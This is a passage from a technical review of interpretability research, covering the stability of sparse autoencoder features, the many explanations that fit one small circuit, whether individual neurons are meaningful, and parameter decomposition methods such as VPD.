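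This could mean that the model has a definite set of features too large for one dictionary, so each run finds a different part of it, or that there are many comparably good ways to divide up the activations. On the first reading, two dictionaries that each drew 131,000 features at random from a pool of 437,000 would share 30 percent, and larger dictionaries should agree more because each would cover more of the pool. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less, which fits better with the second reading. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing the activations rather than as a list of the features the model really uses.

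The amount of disagreement between seeds depends on the method. Overlap was higher with longer training and with the older design that penalizes total strength. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this design with smaller dictionaries found over 90 percent of entries shared. TopK recovered the artificial features best but was less stable between seeds. Agreement between seeds is therefore useful for checking an individual feature, but it can't be the only measure of a good dictionary.

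### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

The same question about uniqueness applies to circuits, and in a small enough network researchers can answer it by checking every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then listed every part of the network that could do the task alone and every way of reading its neurons as logic gates.

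A small example shows how two contradictory readings can both fit. Suppose one neuron computes h = a + 2b, another computes g = 2a + b, and later layers turn the sum h + g into the answer.

| Inputs a, b | h | g | h + g | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

One researcher sets the threshold for h above 0 and the threshold for g above 2, and concludes that h detects whether at least one input is on and g detects whether both are. XOR is then true when the first condition holds and the second doesn't. Another researcher sets the thresholds the other way round and concludes that the neurons have the opposite roles. Both interpretations fit every row of the table.

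We can rule out both accounts by intervening on the network. If we run it on (1, 1) but replace h with its value from the run on (0, 0), the sum becomes 3 and the network outputs 1. Under the first account it should output 0, because "at least one" is now false. Replacing g instead rules out the second account in the same way.

Méloux and colleagues found that interventions don't always narrow down the possible explanations so well. In their XOR network, 85 different circuits gave perfect answers, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They then tested two candidate algorithms by searching for places in the network where swapping activations between runs always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

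As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Teaching a network several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts depend on lenient rules. A circuit passes if it gives the right answers on its own, even if it leaves out neurons that affect the full network. XOR has only four cases to fit, and many of the circuits may differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the output. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of a network's states and to justify each omission causally. They also consider accepting several explanations if each predicts or controls the network well, but that would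 leave open which algorithm the network uses.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about interventions. It studies a flexible form of activation patching. A researcher proposes an algorithm and trains an invertible map that rewrites the network's activations in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's variables. The researcher then swaps those coordinates between two runs, converts the result back into ordinary activations and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

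Researchers usually restrict the map to a rotation, which amounts to assuming that the variables lie along directions. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect match always exists between the network and the algorithm, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
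3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each activation identifies the exact input, the map can recover that input and compute the values the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, it can convert the new combination into an activation that gives the predicted answer. The first assumption ensures that enough unused activations are always available. The map therefore does the computation itself, much as a flexible probe can derive the plural from the word "keys".

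The proof only shows that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to train one. They used the indirect object task on Pythia models with up to 410 million weights. A powerful nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly even to models with random weights. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

### Tests that random networks fail

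The nonlinear map did well on new sentences with familiar names, but much worse when the names had not appeared in its training sentences. An ordinary held-out test would have missed this problem. The test examples have to differ from the training examples enough that the map cannot succeed by memorisation.

Rotations, which are linear maps, also worked better as a test than unrestricted maps. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, a linear map came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

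In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) partly justify restricting the maps to linear ones. They argue that the claim "this network implements this algorithm" is incomplete until someone specifies which maps are allowed. Linear maps are a reasonable choice because later layers can easily read information stored that way. In one network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matching or both mismatched, no group of individual neurons corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but rotating the activations revealed them. A rotation is a modest change of description compared with a map that has several layers of its own.

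They also require that a representation be capable of being wrong. Suppose a network mistakes two slightly different shapes for the same one. A complicated account could build this mistake into the algorithm and match the network perfectly. A simpler account would match it less well but explain the mistake as a misrepresentation. Always choosing the account that matches best would rule out that explanation.

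*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables requires separately assigning parts of the network to them.

Another way to test a method is to use it where the correct answer is already known. Korznikov and colleagues did this with artificial features. The compiled transformers that Miller and colleagues studied allow the same test for circuits, because a known program determines their weights. A method that can't recover the known answer has clearly failed. Success is less conclusive, since compiled weights may be much tidier than trained ones. TopK, for example, recovered artificial features almost perfectly, but on real activations its handicapped versions came close to the fully trained one.

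### Which findings pass

The algorithm for modular addition passes these tests most easily. Its formulas have too few fitted coefficients to encode a lookup table, and deleting its five frequencies destroys the network's ability to do modular addition, which a random network never had. It is still unclear whether only one explanation fits the disputed step that combines the two numbers.

The Othello result passes too, because probes made far more errors on the untrained copy. The indirect object circuit partly passes. Evidence from the weights and a successful prediction support it, but the tests don't show that its 26 heads are the only set that would score as well.

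The evidence for dictionary features is more mixed. Random networks or partly random dictionaries can come close on label quality, variance explained and concept detection, so good results on these measures are not enough. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is stronger evidence, because it responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, while the features in Heap and colleagues' random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. This supports the claim that Claude represents the bridge, but it doesn't show that this particular direction functions as a unit in the model, because an autoencoder trained with a different seed might divide the same information differently. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the network and don't depend on the tool used to study them.

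## Are individual neurons meaningful?

Neurons were the first parts of deep networks that researchers tried to interpret. By 2023, however, most of the field had concluded that neurons in language models responded to too many unrelated inputs to be studied directly.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The doubts began with image models, after Olah and colleagues described InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron in 2020.

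Individual neurons looked less meaningful in language models, and Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Anthropic researchers graded neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. OpenAI's automated labelling project, which Cammarata had started, described about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 percent were interpretable.

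Even the best of those descriptions did badly in an outside test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6 percent with the highest scores. For each neuron, they wrote sentences containing words its description covered and collected sentences on which it fired (had an activation above zero). The neurons fired on only 64 percent of the words their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50 percent of the words that made the neurons fire. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. It also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

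Such errors had not shown up in the original scores because each score was based on ten passages, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". The description can still get a perfect score unless one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is 0.5 percent.

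Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used these neurons. They gave it prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found little or no effect. Changing one neuron would also do little if many neurons did the same job, which weakens this evidence against the descriptions. But the descriptions did little to help find such groups. A probe that read 16 neurons with relevant descriptions scored 0.73 at predicting where a concept appeared, while one that read 16 random neurons scored 0.69.

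### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

All these descriptions concerned what makes a neuron fire. A neuron also adds something to the residual stream, and in newer models this output can be easier to understand.

Neurons in the Llama and Qwen models are more complicated than the ReLU neurons described earlier. Each compares the stream x with two vectors of weights, g (the gate) and u, and its activation is

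a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. If g · x is 4 and u · x is 3, the activation is 11.8. If u · x is −3 instead, the activation is −11.8, and the neuron adds the opposite vector to the stream. One neuron can therefore serve separate functions with its positive and negative activations, which researchers call its two poles.

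*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron has this effect only through its negative pole, so a researcher who looked at its output vector without reversing the sign would miss it.

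Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what neurons add to the residual stream, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This test is more lenient than asking whether a neuron ever does two unrelated things. A neuron that adds "John" through one pole and something unrelated through the other would pass, because it can't do both at the same time. J-lens vectors also account for only a small part of the variance in activations, so a neuron might add a second concept that the lens can't read.

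Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other reasons for abandoning neurons. One was that each layer might represent concepts in its own way, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The other reason was that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed this, since making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

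If that holds widely, a model could store more facts than it has neurons without any neuron representing unrelated properties. Suppose 100 neurons each represent one general property, such as being an astronaut or being French, and each set of three identifies one fact. Those 100 neurons could identify 161,700 facts. Each neuron would be easy to label, but no single label would explain how the model recalls a particular fact.

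### Circuits made of neurons

A readable neuron may still have no effect on the answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, therefore looked for the smallest set of neurons that controls a behaviour. Working at Stanford and the research lab Transluce, they studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each neuron, they calculated

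score = (change in activation between the singular and plural sentences) × (rate at which the right verb's lead changes with that activation).

They kept the neurons with the highest scores, set the others to their average activations, and calculated a faithfulness score much like the one for the IOI circuit. They also measured completeness by averaging out only the circuit, which should make the right verb's lead disappear. If the lead is 4 logits in the full model, 0 with every neuron averaged out and 0.2 with only the circuit averaged out, the completeness score is 0.05, where lower is better.

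Both scores were nearly perfect with about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features needed about as many components. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they represented neurons by the output of the MLP layer rather than by the neurons' activations. If only one neuron fires, only one activation is large, but the vector it adds changes thousands of numbers in the stream. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from outputs. The rest of the gap between neurons and autoencoder features disappeared when Arora and colleagues estimated the rate in the formula more accurately.

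A circuit of neurons also needs no error term, because it uses the activations themselves. An autoencoder doesn't reproduce them perfectly, so the researchers allowed its circuits to include the reconstruction error as an extra component, which has no label.

A circuit can be small without being meaningful, because 200 neurons could control the verb even if no one could say what each one does. Subject-verb agreement in four sentence patterns is also a narrow test. But on a question that required an unstated intermediate step, the same method found small groups of neurons with recognisable roles, such as mapping a city to its state. Steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

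### Looking again at the cat and the car

Cammarata, one of the researchers who described InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons in 2020, argued in a long, informal essay in October 2026 that the group had misread its evidence.

One piece of that evidence was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. The researchers had interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind. According to *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

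Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer had been interpretable, but in the new version he found 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has separate neurons for different kinds. If superposition were what made the original neurons hard to interpret, smaller networks should instead have combined more unrelated things in each neuron.

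He attributes most of the remaining odd combinations to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one pattern and then comes to detect related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to two unrelated strings.

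Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

The increase from 1.7 to 90 percent can't be used to measure how much easier neurons have become to interpret, because the two estimates come from different models and tools, and the newer one counts each pole separately and uses a different standard of success. The retrained InceptionV1 is better evidence that architecture matters because its size and data stayed the same, although Cammarata still judged for himself which neurons were easy to interpret.

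### Testing the descriptions

In November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more systematic study using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one. A router sends each token to a few of these experts, and an additional shared expert processes every token.

In each layer, the selected experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping only the 320 with the strongest activations and setting the other 92.2 percent to zero caused the 2.9 percent rise in loss mentioned earlier. This suggests that a researcher can learn most of what neurons contribute to ordinary prediction by studying their strong activations.

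To find out how many different jobs those strong activations do, the researchers traced which earlier parts of the model caused a neuron to fire and how later parts used its output. They then grouped cases with similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

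AI agents wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways.

A judge model used the neuron explanations to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95 percent of the time. This test is easier than the one Huang and colleagues used, because random text rarely contains near misses, such as "Thursday" for a neuron that responds only to "Wednesday". The judge would also be less reliable at finding activating passages if they were rare. If a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of both activating and non-activating passages, then in 100,000 passages it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron.

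In a harder test, researchers had a model predict the neuron's activation on each token from the description, then replaced the real activations in the network with those predictions. This undid 73 percent of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 nats, and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of that, the description would undo about 0.006. Although the figure applies to text on which the neuron is strongly active, it is much better evidence than a label score because it measures how well the network performs with the predicted activations.

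The agents could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. If a description only captured something correlated with a neuron's real trigger, text based on it would probably not activate the neuron this strongly. This test is less useful for finding what a description leaves out, since text can activate a neuron very strongly through its main trigger without revealing a rare second one.

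### How thresholds change the figures

Whether a neuron has a single function depends heavily on which activations count. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. To see how much the threshold matters, suppose its activation is 10 on each of 100 passages about the *Titanic*, 2 on each of 1,000 passages about other voyages, and 1 on each of 3,000 passages about steam engines.

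| Activations that count | Passages included | Share about the *Titanic* |
|---|---|---|
| At least half the maximum | 100 | 100% |
| The strongest 5 percent | 205 | 49% |
| At least 15 percent of the maximum | 1,100 | 9% |
| All of them | 4,100 | 2% |

The same neuron could reasonably be called a *Titanic* neuron or a neuron for old-fashioned transport. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related functions and seldom makes a neuron unintelligible. In the sets of neurons he has examined more closely, he estimates that about 97 percent are not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations, but these samples are small. He warns against treating any single score as precise, and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

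The sparsity figure also depends on which neurons are counted and how the ones to keep are chosen. inneratom-ai pointed out that the test by Tigges and colleagues left all of the shared expert's neurons on. Counting them raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8 to about 18 percent. Ranking all the active neurons together, instead of keeping a fixed number in each layer, gives 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

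inneratom-ai then ran the test on 23 open models, including 17 ordinary "dense" ones that have no separate experts. Each model had to keep enough neurons to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number needed for each token went up in every dense family.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
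|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, a full list of the neurons needed to predict one token would have about 286,000 entries. The list of neurons that control verb agreement in Llama is much shorter, at 200, because it only has to account for the choice between two forms of a verb, and everything else in the model can stay at its average value.

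Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of the router. If it sends an expert only tokens about cooking, each neuron in that expert will seem to respond only to cooking. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Routing in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends much less on which token is being processed, so this explanation may not apply there.

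### Objections to "already clean"

*MIT Technology Review* also collected reactions to Cammarata's essay. Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, called it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture, since by his estimate researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

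The November studies, which appeared after Potts made his criticism, supply some of the measurements the essay lacked, so "hunch" no longer fairly describes the whole case. Potts's other point is harder to answer, because describing each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of them work together. For the same reason, Hilton could be right about how little researchers understand even if Cammarata is right about neurons. Cammarata says his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

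testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, which is that the results may depend on the text used to study the neurons. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate how they will behave in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may not help there. The post suggests testing descriptions on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, random strings of words, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

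This is a reasonable demand, and the existing tests don't meet it. The 95 percent figure comes from comparisons with random text, and the 2.9 percent rise in loss is an average. Suppose predicting one token in 1,000 requires a skill that depends on weak activations, and zeroing them raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The average loss would rise by only 0.005 nats, or 0.25 percent of a loss of 2 nats, even though the model had almost lost the skill.

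### What would settle the dispute over superposition

Even if most neurons have one function, superposition could exist elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Space is much more limited in the stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and each adds its own vector to a stream only 5,376 numbers wide. Unless most of these vectors repeat one another, many must overlap. Linsefors argues that superposition among the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If this is right, neurons may be the natural units for studying MLP layers, while separating overlapping directions in the stream would still require a tool such as an autoencoder.

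*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a direction keeps its meaning as its strength changes, which both sides often assume. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made a model do a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered a model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that models normally store information like this. But they do show that later layers can treat weak and strong versions of the same direction very differently. A neuron always adds the same direction at varying strengths, so its weak activations could in principle serve a different function from its strong ones.

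The most direct evidence for superposition among neurons would be a circuit like the one Cammarata says is missing from InceptionV1. Suppose neuron A detects one breed of dog, neuron B detects another, and a car activates both. A later neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) gives 0 for either dog alone and 1 for a car. It also gives 1 for a picture of both breeds, but this error does little harm if the two rarely appear together. One clear example would show that networks can learn such a circuit. To show that these circuits are common, researchers would have to search a whole language model and find many more of them than in a comparison model with random weights. If a thorough search found hardly any, that would be good evidence that superposition among neurons is rare.

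Researchers could also check whether the jobs that share a neuron are related. Raters would judge how closely pairs of jobs are related, without knowing which pairs share a neuron and which come from different neurons. The comparison is needed because a person or a language model can find some connection between almost any two things. If superposition had put the jobs together arbitrarily, pairs that share a neuron would seem no more closely related than the others. Cammarata's theory predicts that they would seem much more closely related. If the V-shape explanation of the cat-and-car neuron is right, the neuron should respond to a V on other objects and stop responding to cats when the V is hidden.

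Training language models with different numbers of neurons would test the prediction that neurons take on more unrelated jobs when there are fewer of them. Cammarata found that neurons in smaller image models covered broader categories instead of more arbitrary ones, but language models may be different. In the toy models that Elhage and colleagues built, superposition appeared only when each feature was usually absent, and most features that a language model represents are absent from any given sentence. The theory should therefore work best for language models, and it would have failed if neurons in smaller ones also covered broader categories without taking on unrelated jobs.

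## Splitting the weights into parts with separate jobs

Researchers can study neurons as a fixed set of parts, but only in MLP layers, and each neuron combines thousands of weights. Even a perfect description of the pattern that makes a neuron fire would not identify which of its incoming weights detect that pattern or which earlier parts of the model supply it.

Finding a feature in a model's activations does not directly reveal which weights create, use or transform it, as Cao and colleagues point out. Suppose an autoencoder finds a direction for "plural" in the residual stream halfway through a model. Any earlier head or neuron could have written that direction, and later matrices may or may not read it. A transcoder comes closer to showing what the weights do because it approximates a whole MLP layer, but it has its own weights and may compute the output differently.

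Parameter decomposition instead tries to write the weights themselves as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which the model needs on any one input. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) traces the approach to a 2025 method called attribution-based parameter decomposition, in which each part could take up as much memory as the whole model. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition made the parts much smaller and tested them by removing random combinations, but researchers used it mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small but complete language model, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

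### Pieces that read and write

VPD splits each weight matrix into parameter subcomponents, or pieces. A piece is a rank-one matrix, which means that two vectors define it completely: a read vector v and a write vector u. Given an input x, it outputs

u (v · x).

It measures how much of v the input contains and writes u in proportion. The whole matrix is a sum of such pieces plus a remainder, Δ:

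W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Any matrix larger than a single row or column has infinitely many splits of this kind. Take the two-by-two matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which turns (x, y) into (3x + y, x + 3y). One way to split it is by columns:

- A turns (x, y) into (3x, x).
- B turns (x, y) into (y, 3y).

Another is along the diagonals:

- P turns (x, y) into (2x + 2y, 2x + 2y).
- Q turns (x, y) into (x − y, y − x).

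Both pairs add up to exactly the same matrix, but they differ in how many pieces each input needs.

| Input | Output | Needed from A and B | Needed from P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | A | both |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | B | both |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | both | P |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | both | Q |

The column split gives the shorter description of what the network does if most inputs are like the top two, and the diagonal split does if most are like the bottom two. The four weights alone don't determine which description is shorter, so the method also has to use the data.

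### Deciding what an input needs

VPD trains a second network, the causal importance function, to estimate whether the model needs each piece at each token position. Its output g is between 0 (not needed) and 1 (needed). The method then runs the model with every piece multiplied by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 may be off, on, or anything in between, and the output should stay the same whichever it is. The remainder Δ always has g = 0, so the model should never need it.

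The unneeded pieces must also be tested at partial strength, because a misleading decomposition can give correct outputs when they are all fully off. Suppose the inputs to the small matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A decomposition could contain A, B and P and use A for the first input, B for the second and P for the third, with Δ = −P to keep the sum correct. With the other pieces off, every output is right. But if A stays on at half strength for the input (1, 1), the output becomes (5.5, 4.5) instead of (4, 4). A decomposition with only A and B passes this test, because B adds nothing to the output for (1, 0) at any strength. Without the test, a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training example, which would make it a lookup table rather than an explanation of the network.

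To compare the masked model with the original, VPD uses the KL divergence, D, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

L = ½L_random + ½L_adversarial + β₁L_importance + β₂L_frequency + β₃L_remainder.

- L_random is D when r takes random values.
- L_adversarial is D when an optimiser has searched for the values of r that do the most damage.
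- L_importance is the sum of gᵖ over all pieces, averaged over positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a simple count of the pieces needed.
- L_frequency multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + s), where s is that piece's total of gᵖ over the batch. It penalises pieces that the model needs often.
- L_remainder is the average squared entry of Δ.

The frequency term discourages combining unrelated mechanisms, since two of them can sometimes fit into one rank-one piece. Suppose the model needs a piece at 500 positions in a batch, half for one job and half for another. Splitting the piece in two leaves the importance penalty unchanged, because the total is still 500. But the frequency total falls from 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,480, to 2 × 250 × log₂ 251, or about 3,990, so training favours the split.

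The adversarial search also needs limits. If 1,000 unneeded pieces each push a score up or down by 0.01 at random, they mostly cancel, for a total of about 0.3. A search that could choose pieces separately for each input would keep only those that push the score up, for a total of about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as exploiting noise, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same choices for every text in a batch. This forces it to find systematic faults.

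The importance function is an eight-layer transformer that takes activations from the whole model as input, including those at later tokens. Its listed dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. This again raises the concern that a flexible map could do the computation itself. The main protection is that the function can only force pieces to stay on, so it can't depend on the others being off.

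### A four-layer model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers into pieces, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. After training, 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces remained in use. The model needed about 205 of these, or 2.1 percent, at a typical position.

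| What runs | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces add up to almost the whole model, but the selected ones do not fully reproduce its behaviour. At a loss of 3.02, the typical probability of the right token is 27 percent lower than in the original model. The unneeded pieces must also have some effect, because removing them completely does more damage than leaving them on at random strengths. Replacing activations at only one layer of GPT-4 with the output of the autoencoder mentioned earlier reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10 percent of the compute, though such figures are hard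 to compare across models.

The decomposition withstands only a short adversarial search for combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal harms the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching, the masked model's predictions differ from the original's by 0.83 nats. The difference grows to 3.8 nats after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would differ from the original by at most 10.8 nats, so the removals found after 320 steps make the predictions far worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust, but they don't know how robust a good one should be.

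Many of the pieces have recognisable jobs. One in the second attention layer responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another responds to words for points in time, such as "December" and "2002". In a test where a language model had to pick out the one passage that did not involve a given piece, VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders when importances below 0.1 were ignored.

VPD also seems less prone than transcoders to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one general feature into many narrow ones. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the entries they were given. A good method should behave this way if the model has a definite number of parts, but the result doesn't show that each run finds the same parts.

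### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with reconstructions and measured how much the loss rose. For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did, whether they counted those units as pieces per matrix, pieces per layer or total parameters. But VPD had been trained to preserve the model's final predictions, whereas the transcoders had been trained, as they normally are, to copy each layer's output, including details that may not affect the predictions.

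When the researchers retrained the transcoders to preserve the final predictions too, VPD lost its clear lead. The result now depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's residual stream or one that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders.

| Method | Rise in loss with original inputs | Rise in loss with inputs containing earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
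| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders score best on the test they were trained for but do very badly on the other. A transcoder that had learned what an MLP layer does should handle both, so these seem to have learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. VPD never scores best, but its score hardly changes between tests. This supports its faithfulness, though some of the stability is expected because VPD, unlike the transcoders, was trained with many kinds of partial removal.

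### Attention spread over several heads

The analysis of the circuit for indirect objects treated each attention head as a unit, but most of VPD's pieces extend across all the heads in a layer.

To decide where to attend, a head multiplies a query vector, computed at the current token, by a key vector, computed at an earlier one. Splitting the query and key matrices into pieces turns this score into a sum over pairs of pieces:

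score = Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · y),

where x is the activation at the current token and y the activation at the earlier one. Each term is large only if the query piece responds to x, the key piece responds to y, and their write vectors match within that head. The model also rotates these vectors by an amount that depends on the distance between the tokens, so a pair may match well at some distances and badly at others.

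In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece are needed at nearly every position. They match best when the tokens are close together, so this one pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens. The effect is strongest in one head, which a researcher studying heads one by one would call the "previous-token head". Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from those tokens, although the evidence for this is weak.

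The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, over a short range in some heads and a long range in others.

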